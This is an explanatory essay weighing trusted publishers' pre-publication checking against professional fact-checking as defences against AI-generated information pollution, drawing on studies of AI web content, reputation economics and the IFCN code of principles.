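# Trusted publishers and professional fact-checking as responses to AI-generated information pollution

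## Checking before publication and checking afterwards

Fact-checking means finding out whether a statement, picture or recording is accurate. News organisations do some of it before they publish. Other organisations, most founded since 2000, check claims that are already circulating. Both practices are older than generative AI, which produces text, images, audio and video on request. Generative AI has made plausible material almost free to produce, but checking whether that material is true still takes time and money.

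People who want to limit the damage from AI-generated information pollution can rely on *trusted publishers* or pay for *professional fact-checking services*. Trusted publishers are organisations that select and check material before release, put their names to it and have a reputation to lose. Their checks on sources, authors and claims before publication are called *due diligence*. Professional fact-checking services are specialist organisations that investigate claims already in circulation and publish a verdict with the evidence.

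### How much synthetic material there is

*Synthetic information pollution* is cheap AI-generated material that makes reliable information harder to find or recognise, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. The definition is deliberately broad enough to include a page of medical advice that someone generated to earn advertising money without checking whether it was right, because such a page makes a doctor's opinion harder to find. The Khazanah Research Institute notes that some experts call this kind of material "careless speech" to distinguish it from disinformation. By contrast, public debate usually treats the problem as one of fabricated images and cloned voices that fool people, as Di Salvo observes in *Made for the feed*.

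AI-generated text is not necessarily false, either. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English-language websites from the Internet Archive and classed roughly 35% of those newly published by mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. They found no significant link between the amount of AI text in each month's sample and factual errors, although three-quarters of the American adults they surveyed believed they were running into more errors. The test used about thirty monthly samples, so it could have missed a modest effect. It also covered only text, and Dolezal and colleagues expect fabricated images to do more direct harm because people have long treated photographs as evidence.

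Estimates of the total volume depend on what researchers count. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages from the same archive in July. Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English-only pages was 32.8%, about three times as high. Part of the gap comes from method. Bestvater and colleagues counted the pages that one detector flagged, whereas Visokay and colleagues used two detectors, corrected for how often each was estimated to miss AI text or wrongly flag human writing, and left out pages with very little text. It is unclear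 whether this explains the whole gap, so these studies seem more reliable for the trend than for the level.

AI's share of web pages is rising and, by the larger study's estimate, the rise has sped up from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since. *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (Axios, 2026) reports an analysis by the marketing agency Graphite, which found that AI has written about half of new English-language articles since early 2025, with no further rise. Both findings can be true because Graphite measured new articles, while the other figures cover everything on the web at a given moment. If half of each month's new articles come from AI, its share of all pages keeps rising as new pages are added to old ones.

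AI text is also unevenly distributed across the web. Visokay and colleagues found it on 29.5% of .com pages in August 2026 but on only about 6% of .gov and .edu pages, and they traced nearly four-fifths of the growth to the sites that other sites link to least. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who reads only well-known sites. It is weak evidence about social media feeds, where pictures can spread without links and which an archive of public webpages mostly misses.

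### What faking costs and what checking costs

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) describes a "cost collapse" in deception, in which work that once needed a video editor, a graphic designer or a voice actor now needs a prompt. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write false or misleading news articles, then had an AI agent with web search investigate them. An article cost an average of 1.45 US cents to generate and 17.86 cents to check, about twelve times as much. The ratio was 3.6 for the most expensive generator and 169 for the cheapest.

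The ratio of twelve probably understates the work for human checkers, because the checker in this experiment was a machine and could not settle claims that required an expert or records outside the public web. Helfand (2025) says that *Vaunted*, an article about *The New Yorker*'s checking department, had seventy-nine errors when it was submitted and took perhaps a dozen hours on the phone with the checker. But the ratio also exaggerates the problem in another way, because most fakes find no audience and need no check, and one investigation of a popular fake covers every copy of it.

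What matters, then, is the total load. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026), a paper about scientific publishing, gives a condition that carries over to news. Filtering works only while

cost of checking one item × number of items ≤ total checking capacity.

A desk with 40 staff-hours a day that needs half an hour to check each picture can check 80 pictures a day. If 800 arrive, it has to find more staff, check faster, or decide about nine in ten of them without checking them. A desk that rejects everything from strangers is doing the last of these, and it will reject some genuine pictures.

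*Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton report that grew out of a workshop of journalists, technologists and researchers, describes another burden on checkers. Dismissing something true now takes almost no effort, because anyone can call a genuine photograph machine-made. This advantage is usually called the "liar's dividend", and it means that checkers have to defend real pictures as well as expose false ones.

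### One flood picture, two routes

Suppose someone uses an image generator to make a picture of a high street under two metres of water, then posts it with a caption falsely claiming that the river flooded a named town that morning.

The flood picture reaches a newspaper's picture desk, the editors who choose photographs. Had it come from a news agency, the desk would have relied largely on other people's checks. In the chain Kaptur describes, the photographer vouches for the frame, the agency for the photographer, and the outlet for the agency. The chain nearly always holds, but Kaptur gives a recent example of its failure, a series of pictures from the Iran war that began appearing in the German press in early 2026. The flood picture comes from a stranger, so somebody has to examine it. Reuters' *Leveraging User Generated Content for Success* lists the usual methods: the data stored in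 the file, satellite imagery, and geolocation, which means matching what is visible in the picture to a place on the map. An editor compares the shopfronts with street photographs of the town, finds no match, and drops the picture.

An editor can reject a picture because of doubt alone, without proving that it is fake. According to an account in ThePrint, the Reuters journalists who check images sort through hundreds of photos and videos a day and may publish a dozen. News desks sometimes publish a picture they cannot verify. *The New York Times* did so with a photograph of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro that President Trump had shared, because its editors thought it newsworthy enough to print with an explanation. Trusting News' *As AI images flood the internet* quotes one of those editors as saying that "currently there is no tool that unequivocally verifies images".

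The newspaper drops the picture of the flood, so its readers never see it. But the picture is still on social media, and thousands of people share it within a day or two. Dropping it would achieve nothing at that point, so a fact-checker looks for the earliest copy, searches the file for traces of an AI generator, calls the town hall, and publishes an article explaining why the picture is false.

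Fact-checkers did much the same after the flash flood on the border of Nepal and Tibet on August 26, 2026. Full Fact's *Fake footage of Nepal-Tibet flood circulates online* examines a video that users had shared thousands of times. The video carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that showed it came from Google's AI, and motorbikes appeared and vanished in the water. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Before And After Images Of Nepal Flood Damage*, found watermarks from OpenAI's tools in a pair of still images. These cases were fairly easy because the AI tools had left watermarks. O'Rourke (2024), in *Fabricated photo appears to show Gatlinburg, Tennessee, flooded*, quoted the city, which called the image an AI photo. The Facebook post dates from September 30 and the article from October 3.

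A picture desk needs a reason to believe a picture before publishing it, while a fact-checker needs evidence against it that is strong enough to print. When the desk rejects a picture, it protects its own audience but not people who see the picture elsewhere. A fact-check is written for anyone who has seen the picture, but it reaches them only afterwards.

### Authentication, verification and transparency

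Both the editor and the fact-checker face more than one question about the flood picture. Schellmann and colleagues separate three activities that people often lump together as fact-checking:

- **Authentication** asks whether the file is what it purports to be, for example a photograph that a camera took.
- **Verification** asks whether the claim is true.
- **Transparency** concerns the reader, who may or may not be able to see how anyone established the answer.

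Their example is a photograph of a missile remnant outside a school in Israel. Showing that the photograph is genuine takes a good deal of work and still doesn't establish whether the fragment came from an Iranian missile. To find that out, reporters had to ask experts about the fragment itself.

With floods, the first two questions often have different answers. The Gatlinburg image failed on both counts. Dawn's *Viral image of flood victims is not from 2025 Punjab floods* (2025) concerns a photograph of children surrounded by water, which users falsely presented as new when it was at least five years old. After the Nepal flood, Nicholas (2026), in *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster*, found AI images circulating alongside clips of floods in other countries. Dawn's *Thai police apologise for AI-modified flood relief image* describes the reverse case. A police unit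 ran a real photograph of its relief boat through Google's AI, which added helmets and body armour to unarmed officers in life vests, although the officers and the rescue supplies were real.

A perfect detector of AI images would have flagged the Thai police image but let through the old photograph from Pakistan, which arguably misled people more. The same limit applies to a *provenance record*, data attached to a file that shows where it came from and how it was altered. Such a record can show that a camera took the flood picture on a certain day, but not that the caption names the right river.

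The picture desk does badly on transparency. Newsroom checking happens mostly out of sight, as Schellmann and colleagues point out, and many readers don't know it exists. A photograph that three editors spent a morning checking looks the same to readers as one that nobody examined. Some newsrooms now publish notes on how they reported a story, while fact-checkers publish an account of their checking as their main product.

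### Two jobs with one name

*Fact-Checking as Idea and Practice in Journalism* (Graves and Amazeen, 2019) distinguishes "internal" fact-checking, which corrects a text before publication, from "external" fact-checking, which publicly assesses a text after publication. Internal fact-checking began about seventy years earlier.

Checking before publication began at American magazines. Fabry (2017), in *Here's How the First Fact-Checkers Were Able to Do Their Jobs*, identifies *Time*'s first checker as Nancy Ford. The founders hired her in 1923 as a secretarial assistant, and she was soon verifying names and dates in finished articles. By 1927, the magazine's checkers put a dot over every word, red if a reference book confirmed it, black if a newspaper did, and green if the word was uncheckable or the checker had taken the author's word for it. From the start, checking was also a way for magazines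 to protect themselves. *The New Yorker* became strict in 1927 after an error-filled profile of the poet Edna St. Vincent Millay led her mother to threaten a libel suit, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

Most daily newspapers, with tighter deadlines, never employed dedicated fact-checkers and left the work to reporters and copy editors. The big newsweeklies of the 1980s had about one checker for every three or four correspondents. They later reduced the number of dedicated checkers, though accounts of the cuts at *Time* differ. Graves and Amazeen write that *Time* and *Newsweek* closed their checking departments in 1996, while Fabry, writing in *Time*, says that the magazine kept its operation but moved some of the checking to the writers.

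External fact-checking grew out of concern about deceptive campaign advertisements. After the American presidential election of 1988, many reporters felt that they had let such advertisements go unchallenged, and in the 1990s newspapers began to print analyses of them. The website Snopes began checking urban legends in 1995. FactCheck.org followed in 2003, and PolitiFact and *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker in 2007. By February 2018 there were 149 such operations in 53 countries, and more than a third of them did not belong to a news organisation. Fact-checkers have since shifted their attention from politicians' statements towards viral hoaxes, a change that the researcher Lucas Graves and his co-authors call the "debunking turn" (Poynter, 2023). This shift is why a fact-checker might now examine a flood picture.

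"What's different is the mission," Graves told Fabry. Magazine checkers catch their own magazine's mistakes, while fact-checking organisations look for other people's. Some newsrooms now do both. Policy Circle's *The collapse of trust* notes that in 2023 the BBC replaced its fact-checking unit with BBC Verify, a team built to authenticate images and video. Such a team can use its findings to keep a picture off the air or to debunk it publicly.

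### Trusting the source or testing the claim

Readers have a similar choice. They can use *source-level vetting*, which means deciding whether to believe something by who published it, or *claim-level vetting*, which means investigating the claim itself. Someone who dismisses the flood post because it comes from an unknown account is vetting the source, while someone who calls a cousin in the town to check is vetting the claim.

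Most people usually judge information by its source or by cruder signs. Schellmann and colleagues note that people meet far more information than they could verify, so they rely on search rank, professional-looking design and trust in institutions. AI has made professional design nearly useless as a sign of reliability. Trust in a publisher is a better guide, and one judgment covers thousands of articles without requiring knowledge of their subjects. Readers who cannot judge a publisher themselves can use a *source rating*, a score or certificate that an outside body gives a publisher for reliability.

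Trusting a publisher saves readers effort only if the publisher does the checking. A newspaper that ran the flood picture would lose readers only if they found out, so its incentive to check depends heavily on the *detection rate*, the chance that a publisher's careless or false report is exposed. Rival newspapers and fact-checkers both expose some of these reports, which suggests that publishers may need fact-checkers.

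The two kinds of checking also differ in how they can be funded. A fact-check of the flood picture is close to a *public good*: many people can use it at once, and it is hard to withhold from those who do not pay, so markets supply too little of it. Zhang and Zhang (2025) model this formally in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, where each reader who verifies something slightly improves the information supply for everyone but is not paid for it. A publisher is somewhat better placed because it can sell subscriptions to the edition that left the picture out, even if the facts in that edition soon reach people who never subscribed.

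Checking by publishers before release could replace fact-checking of what is already circulating only if readers went to those publishers, or at least disbelieved what they saw elsewhere, and if the publishers kept checking carefully even when carelessness is cheaper. No fact-checker would have to deal with the flood picture if everyone got their news from news desks that rejected it, but the picture reached its audience without going through one. Expanding fact-checking instead would require someone to fund work that mostly benefits people who do not pay for it, and fact-checkers would have to get their verdict on the picture to those who saw it while it still matters to them.

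## The case for relying on trusted publishers

Vetting publishers takes less effort than vetting individual claims, and the saving grows with the number of fakes. If that number rises tenfold, someone who vets each claim has ten times as much to investigate, while someone who relies on ten outlets still has only ten judgments to make, each of which can last for years.

Relying on trusted publishers works only if readers ignore unknown sources by default. Someone who sees a picture of a flood on a stranger's account can treat it as no evidence either way and wait to see whether a newspaper they trust reports a flood. Better image generators do not weaken this rule, because it does not depend on spotting flaws in the picture.

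Readers who ignore photographs from strangers also miss genuine ones. In a flood, for example, many of the first photographs come from residents. A picture desk can check these, so a genuine photograph may still reach readers through a publisher an hour or a day later. That is soon enough for someone reading about a distant town, but too late for someone deciding whether to leave a house by the river. Forgers can also put a newspaper's logo on a fake, so readers can rely on the logo only when they see it on the newspaper's own site.

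### Lemons and brand names

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) explains what can happen to a market when buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. His main example is used cars, and "lemons" is American slang for the bad ones.

Suppose that the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. If everyone could see the quality, buyers and owners could both gain from trading. But suppose only the owners can see it. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so they refuse to pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, the average falls to 0.375, and buyers value that at about 0.56. The same thing happens at any price, so nobody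 trades. Akerlof concludes that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out as well as the money cheated buyers lose.

Howell and Potgieter (2023), in *AI-generated lemons*, apply this argument to AI-generated text on social media platforms and in scientific journals. They are mainly concerned that large amounts of very cheap, low-quality text will crowd out better work. In news, a reporter who spends a week on a story about flood defences might compete with a hundred generated articles on the same subject. If readers cannot tell them apart, the reporter's story earns about as much as any of the others, which won't cover a week's wages. Some reporters give up, the average article gets worse, and readers grow warier of all news, including the good reporting that remains.

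Sellers also have reasons to keep information from buyers. The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Hidden AI in Commercial Artwork* (2026) summarises law professor Jacob Noti-Victor's argument that copyright law and worries about marketability give producers financial reasons to hide their use of AI. A market study described in the University of Florida's *"AI slop" hurts consumers and creators* (2026) found that low-quality AI content hurts consumers and professional creators, but that AI content could eventually benefit both if it became good enough. The lemons argument therefore applies to unreliable text that readers cannot recognise, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Dolezal and colleagues found no link between AI text and factual errors, which is a reason not to equate AI text with unreliable text.

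Akerlof includes brand names among his answers to the lemons problem. A brand indicates quality and lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying from the company again. He points to chain restaurants on American highways, whose customers are mostly passing through and don't know which local restaurants are good. Someone reading about a flood in a town they have never visited is in much the same position, and can use a newspaper's name to judge whether the report is likely to be reliable.

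But news is harder to judge than a hamburger. A diner knows by the end of the meal whether it was any good, whereas someone who believed the flood picture may never learn that the street was dry. Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, studied markets in which customers judge quality imperfectly even after using the product. In his model, better firms still end up with more customers, because fewer people leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. So reputation can survive some confusion among readers, as long as some of them eventually notice the difference in quality.

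Howell and Potgieter propose a related remedy, a credible signal that the creator of a text is authentic. It would help readers find human writing, but not necessarily careful writing, since people can be careless and careful publishers can use AI. Readers need a publisher's name to show that someone checked the work.

### When lemons get past the brand

Publishers have to keep low-quality work out of their pages, which is harder when AI makes text easy to generate. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) models this problem for academic journals and other bodies that certify submissions, such as app stores. In the model, a journal's acceptance of a paper is worth more when a larger share of the papers it accepts are genuine contributions. Authors divide their effort between substance and presentation. If reviewers reward presentation, authors have a reason to polish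 a paper instead of improving the research, and AI makes polishing easier. A previously harmless review process can therefore become harmful even though the reviewers behave exactly as before.

Credibility can also collapse suddenly. When a journal accepts more junk, acceptance there is worth less, so fewer good authors submit, and the share of genuine papers falls further. In the model, once the amount of junk passes a certain point, good authors stop submitting altogether.

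Bichler and Gopal also cite an experiment suggesting that reviewers can learn little from text alone. In a journal founded by AI agents, reviewers who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of 16 corrected versions.

Newspapers have an advantage over journals because they commission much of what they print and can refuse work from strangers. But they too lose their value to readers if they start judging stories by how professional they look. The most important checks go beyond the text or picture, such as calling the town hall.

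### Raising trust or fighting falsehoods

Careful publishers do little good if readers don't believe them. In psychological experiments, people reject true news about as often as they accept fake news. In *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) argue that rejecting true news matters far more, because people encounter much more true news than false.

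They simulated a thousand people reading news and gave the whole population an information score, which rises when people accept reliable news and falls when they accept misinformation. On average, the score is

100 × [(1 − C) × R − C × M],

where C is misinformation's share of the news people see, R is the share of reliable news that they accept, and M is the share of misinformation that they accept. From earlier studies, Acerbi and colleagues set C at 5%, R at 60% and M at 30%. That gives 57 points for reliable news, minus 1.5 for misinformation, or 55.5.

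A perfect campaign against misinformation, after which nobody believed any of it, would add only 1.5 points, while each percentage point of extra trust in reliable news adds 0.95. By this formula, trust would have to rise by about 1.6 points to do as much good as the perfect campaign. Acerbi and colleagues report that one point is enough in their simulations. Either increase is tiny compared with eliminating all belief in misinformation. Even if people began by accepting 90% of misinformation, an increase of about four points would match the perfect campaign in the simulations.

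The result depends mostly on C. By the same formula, the increase in trust needed to match the perfect campaign is:

| Misinformation's share of news seen | Extra trust in reliable news needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 percentage points |
| 10% | 3.3 points |
| 20% | 7.5 points |
| 50% | 30 points |

C measures what people see, so a million generated pages that nobody visits leave it unchanged. Visokay and colleagues found most of the growth in AI text on the sites that other sites link to least. Altay, Berriche and Acerbi, in *Misinformation on Misinformation*, likewise argue that people are more alarmed about online misinformation than the evidence on how common it is warrants. The difference between what exists and what people see is probably the best reason to think that a large increase in fakes need not cause a large increase in false beliefs.

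The 5% figure has weaknesses, though. It comes from studies that counted news from unreliable outlets but left out people's own posts, group chats and memes, where the flood picture would spread. The studies cover the United States and Europe, and Acerbi and colleagues warn that misinformation may be more common in the global south. They were also published before anyone could make a convincing flood picture in seconds.

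The score also weights every item equally, so a false evacuation order counts the same as a wrong football result. Acerbi and colleagues reply that a piece of reliable information could counter each harmful falsehood, and that accepting the correction would do as much good as accepting the falsehood does harm. That may be right, but it requires someone to produce the corrections, as fact-checkers do.

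Nieman Lab (2022) objected that, with the public so polarised, debunking a piece of fake news is probably easier than increasing trust in reliable news broadly. The simulation compares the effects of two hypothetical changes, not how difficult each would be to achieve, so its results don't show which is easier.

The experiments that Acerbi and colleagues review had mixed results. In several studies, people found a story and its publisher more credible when a box explained who reported the story and why. Labels rating the reliability of news sources often had no effect. A digital literacy programme increased acceptance of news from prominent mainstream outlets but reduced it for less prominent ones, which would harm a good local paper. One intervention raised trust in the media by combining fact-checks with opinion pieces defending journalism.

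Fear of fakes may help established publishers. Thorson found in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* (2024) that news coverage of misinformation can increase trust in the media, and that Americans see established outlets as a defense against a distorted information environment. An experiment at the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* tested whether concern about AI fakes also brings readers to a paper they trust.

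The case for relying on trusted publishers is compatible with keeping fact-checkers. Acerbi and colleagues say explicitly that existing efforts against misinformation should continue, because they are part of the reason it is rare. Their argument is about where to spend any additional money. It also assumes that the sources they class as reliable remain reliable. If publishers stopped checking what they publish, greater trust in them would make things worse.

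### When checking pays

The risk of losing readers is not always enough to stop a publisher from saving money by checking less. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) considers firms whose customers cannot judge quality before they buy and cannot go to court if the product disappoints them. It assumes that if a firm cheats one customer, every customer finds out and never returns. Even then, firms would cheat if competition had pushed prices down to cost, because they would lose no extra profit when their customers left. Honesty is more profitable only when a firm earns a continuing profit on honest sales, and that future profit is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

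The same reasoning gives a condition for publishers. Suppose a publisher earns a margin *m* in each period that readers trust it. It saves *s* by skipping its checks once. Someone exposes the lapse with probability *q* (the detection rate), and readers then leave for good. The publisher values next period's money at a fraction *d* of money now, so if *d* = 0.9, £100 next period is worth £90 to it today.

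The profits that the publisher puts at risk are those from the next period onwards. Their value today is

*dm* + *d*²*m* + *d*³*m* + … = *d·m*/(1 − *d*).

It loses this sum with probability *q*, so its expected loss from skipping the checks is *q* times as much. Diligence pays if

*s* ≤ *q·d·m*/(1 − *d*).

The right-hand side is the largest saving the publisher would turn down to protect its reputation. The publisher faces the same choice in every period, so if skipping checks once is unprofitable, skipping them repeatedly is too. The numbers below are illustrative.

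| Case | *m* | *d* | *q* | Largest saving it would turn down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18 |
| Lower margin | 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 5.4 |
| Lower detection rate | 10 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 4.5 |
| Lower margin and lower detection rate | 3 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.35 |
| Less concern for the future | 10 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 8 |

In the starting case, future profits are worth 90, and a lapse in checking has a one-in-five chance of being noticed and losing them, for an average loss of 18. Although most lapses go unnoticed, the publisher therefore has a strong incentive to keep checking, and would do so even if a single lapse saved it well over a full period's profit.

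But it weakens quickly. If the margin falls from 10 to 3, the limit falls from 18 to 5.4. Publishers' falling income threatens checking because it leaves them with less money to pay for checks and less to lose if they are caught skipping them. A publisher that expects to close soon has a low *d*, because it won't be around to earn the profits its reputation would bring.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, reached a similar result from the customer's side. High-quality goods have to sell for more than they cost to make, because otherwise sellers would cut quality and profit until buyers caught on. An earlier version, Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calls cutting quality in this way "milking" a reputation. It shows that the extra amount customers must pay equals the interest rate multiplied by the cost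 the seller could save by cutting quality. The publisher's condition requires the same margin when exposure is certain, and five times that margin when the chance of exposure is one in five. Part of the price of a subscription to a careful newspaper is therefore, in effect, a payment for staying careful.

Delayed exposure has a similar effect to a low detection rate. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, found that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality only after a lag. If the publisher in the starting case expected exposure to take five periods instead of one, the limit would fall from 18 to about 12.

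The model also gives a reason to distrust unknown sources besides saving time. In Shapiro's 1980 paper, new firms must at first sell at the price of the lowest quality, whatever they produce. If customers paid newcomers more than that, anyone could set up a firm, sell rubbish at a good price for one period and leave. The same would happen online if readers trusted every new site by default, because a new name costs almost nothing. Distrusting new sites removes that profit, but unfortunately it also means that an honest new publisher has to do careful work for some time before many people believe it.

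### Do readers really leave?

The condition assumes that readers abandon a publisher for good after one exposed lapse. *Why do so few people share fake news?* (Altay, Hacquin and Mercier, 2020) provides some evidence for this. In its first experiment, 1,040 Americans saw three or four news stories from an invented outlet or an acquaintance, then rated their trust in the source on a seven-point scale. A fake story after three true ones lowered trust by 0.98 points, while a true story after three fake ones raised it by only 0.30.

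In a second experiment, with 1,532 people, a fake story lowered trust in the source by 0.95 points even when it favoured the participant's own political side. In both experiments, only sources that had shared no fake stories received trust ratings similar to those of mainstream media. In a survey that Altay and colleagues cite, 63% of Americans said they had stopped getting news from an outlet because of fake news.

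These findings are better evidence that exposure drives readers away than that it drives away as many as the starting case assumes. One fake in four stories is a far worse record than one fake in a year of daily newspapers, and people have habits and loyalties towards real newspapers that they don't have towards an invented website. Some well-known publishers have survived serious lapses. If exposure drives away only half the readers, the limit in the starting case falls from 18 to 9.

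The experiments also used fakes that an earlier group of participants had rated as much less accurate than the true stories, so many participants could presumably tell without help that something was wrong. A newspaper's readers would not notice anything wrong with a convincing AI-generated picture of a flood.

### Who exposes careless publishers?

The detection rate depends mostly on people outside the publisher. Klein and Leffler assumed that customers freely share what they know, and noted that firms would gain more from cheating if communication were worse. News readers often have nothing to share because they don't know that a report was wrong.

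Some readers can tell when a story is false. If a newspaper prints a fake picture of a flood in their town, residents can see that their high street is dry, and a few will write in. Readers are much less able to check a story about a foreign war or a medical trial. A publisher that cares only about its reputation will therefore check most carefully for errors its readers can catch, such as a misspelled local councillor's name, and may take more risks with claims that hardly anyone can test.

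Rival publishers can investigate more than readers can, and they may win customers by exposing a competitor's errors. Many rivals often report the same fact. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026), a paper on how to pay publishers for news used in AI answers, found that a cited news fact appears in the reporting of 22.4 publishers on average. Some of those reports are independent, while others repeat another outlet's. If twenty newspapers each call the town hall to check a story, one paper's careless error will soon be obvious. Copying that error would instead make it look better confirmed, because it would appear in twenty places.

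Courts can impose heavier penalties than readers can, and the threat of a libel suit helped make *The New Yorker* strict about accuracy in 1927. But libel law only covers false reports that damage someone's reputation, so a picture of a flood that never happened may frighten thousands of people without giving any of them grounds to sue.

Times Higher Education's *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing* points out that academic journals risk removal from citation databases if they fail to catch AI-written papers. Database operators are therefore a further safeguard, because they can punish a journal even if its readers never notice the fakes.

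Fact-checkers are also obvious candidates for exposing publishers' mistakes, which makes it difficult to replace them completely with trusted publishers. Suppose a publisher could save 10 by skipping its checks. At a detection rate of 0.2, it would turn down any saving up to 18, so it keeps checking. Now suppose fact-checkers account for most of that detection rate, and it falls to 0.05 when they close. The publisher would then turn down savings only up to 4.5, so it does better by skipping its checks. Readers who had moved to trusted publishers for their diligence would get less of it, and they would be slower to find out because fewer people would be looking for errors. Replacing fact-checkers would therefore make trusted publishers less reliable, unless rivals, courts or readers exposed mistakes instead.

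Publishers might keep some of their standards out of professional pride, a motive Klein and Leffler deliberately left out by assuming that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. But pride can conflict with cost. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Cylon Problem and Informational Power* describes how the American newspaper chain McClatchy introduced an AI tool that turns its journalists' reporting into new articles. A senior manager said the company would put reporters' names on these articles unless their contracts allowed them to refuse. A byline means that a particular journalist stands behind a story, so this practice would use reporters' reputations to sell text that a machine had rewritten.

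Under the reputation model, no one has to check everything publishers print. In the starting case, a publisher that could save 10 by skipping its checks will keep making them as long as the chance of a lapse being detected is above about 0.11, or one in nine. A modest number of well-chosen investigations could therefore keep many publishers careful, even on stories no outsider ever examines. Most of the benefit would go to newspaper readers who never see a fact-check.

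## The case for professional fact-checking

Fact-checkers expose careless publishers, but much of their work concerns social media, where most posts appear without anyone checking them. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which sets standards for the profession, surveys its members every year. In its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 78.1% of organisations named Meta's platforms (Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Threads) as a source of the false content they dealt with. About 60% named X, and nearly as many named TikTok. This material would still reach people even if every newspaper checked every picture perfectly.

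Careful publishers can also spread falsehoods by quoting people accurately. *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), a brief on Hungary's 2026 election from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), gives an example. EDMO is an EU-funded network of fact-checkers and researchers, and the brief draws on the work of the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz. It reports that the foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, accused NATO's secretary-general of making a "pro-war" statement about sending troops to Ukraine. Szijjártó had joined two sentences from different parts of a speech. The troops in the speech were peacekeepers that some allies had offered to send if there was a peace agreement. A newspaper could have quoted Szijjártó word for word and still misled its readers, unless someone looked up the speech.

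Once a fact-checker has checked a claim, other people can use the result instead of repeating the work. In IFCN's survey, 96.4% of organisations put none of their fact-checks behind a paywall, and 62.8% did not block the programs that AI companies use to copy web pages. The same article can therefore serve readers, picture desks, chatbots and volunteers. According to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), Meta's Oversight Board, a quasi-independent body that reviews the company's moderation, has urged Meta not to replace fact-checkers with user-written notes, partly because those notes often rely on fact-checks.

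Fact-checkers can correct publishers, too. In March 2026, the Hungarian authorities stopped a Ukrainian van that was carrying money and gold. Ripost, a pro-government outlet, illustrated the story with an AI-generated photo that exaggerated the amount of money and made the arrested bank officers look like mafiosi. The fact-checker Lakmusz identified the image as AI-generated. Exposure may do little harm to an outlet like Ripost if its readers enjoy what it prints, but other people who come across the picture can learn from the fact-check that it isn't real.

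### How a fact-check works

Fact-checkers first have to find out what is spreading, so they follow speeches and social media and ask readers to send in claims. They also share what they find. Every month, 55 organisations from all EU countries and Norway answer a questionnaire for EDMO, which uses the answers in a brief on Europe's most persistent false narratives, as its coordinator told the EESC, an EU advisory body.

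Fact-checkers then choose a claim to check. Most fact-checking organisations are small, and 61.7% of those in IFCN's survey had ten or fewer full-time employees. The claim must be one that evidence can settle. "Hungary needs a bigger army" is an opinion, whereas "this politician wants to bring back conscription" can be true or false. In October 2025, the youth wing of Fidesz, then Hungary's governing party, campaigned on that kind of factual claim. It used a video in which Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi, a politician from the opposition party Tisza, appeared to say "we should reintroduce mandatory military service".

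The next step is to trace the claim to its origin, which means finding the earliest copy of a picture or the full recording of a quotation. In this case, the campaign had cut off the start of the sentence. Ruszin-Szendi had said that the situation in Hungary did *not* warrant reintroducing military service.

A full recording can settle a dispute about a quotation, but other claims require official records, data or an expert. IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* sets out detailed rules for using evidence. Fact-checkers must use primary sources where suitable ones exist, and must check each key element of a claim against more than one named source unless only one is relevant. They must present evidence that appears to support the claim as well as evidence against it. Where possible, they ask whoever made the claim for supporting evidence, but they can go ahead if no reply comes.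 If the speaker adds caveats when replying, fact-checkers can still check the original claim.

Many fact-checkers give their verdict as a rating. PolitiFact, for example, uses a six-point scale that runs from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Ratings are quick to read, and a platform can act on them automatically, but two careful people can disagree about whether a claim is half true or mostly false.

The published article has to identify its sources in enough detail for a reader to repeat the work, except where naming someone would endanger them. It may also be useful long after it appears. The false quotation about military service later reappeared in a government pamphlet for pensioners. By then, anyone who doubted it could look up the answer.

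The code requires fact-checkers to correct their mistakes openly and try to reach people who saw the original. Signatories must also tell readers that they can complain to the IFCN about breaches of the code.

Some fact-checkers now start work before a false claim appears. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, collected advice from fact-checkers in Hungary and four nearby countries. One recommendation is to publish explanations of complicated subjects such as postal voting before an election, so that voters already understand them when rumours begin.

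### What the network's code requires

Anyone can call themselves a fact-checker. IFCN launched its code in September 2016 to help the public tell non-partisan fact-checkers from imitations that politicians and their allies had set up (Poynter, 2020). IFCN is part of the Poynter Institute, an American non-profit that trains journalists. The code had 82 signatories in April 2020 and has about 180 now, judging by the response rate to the latest survey.

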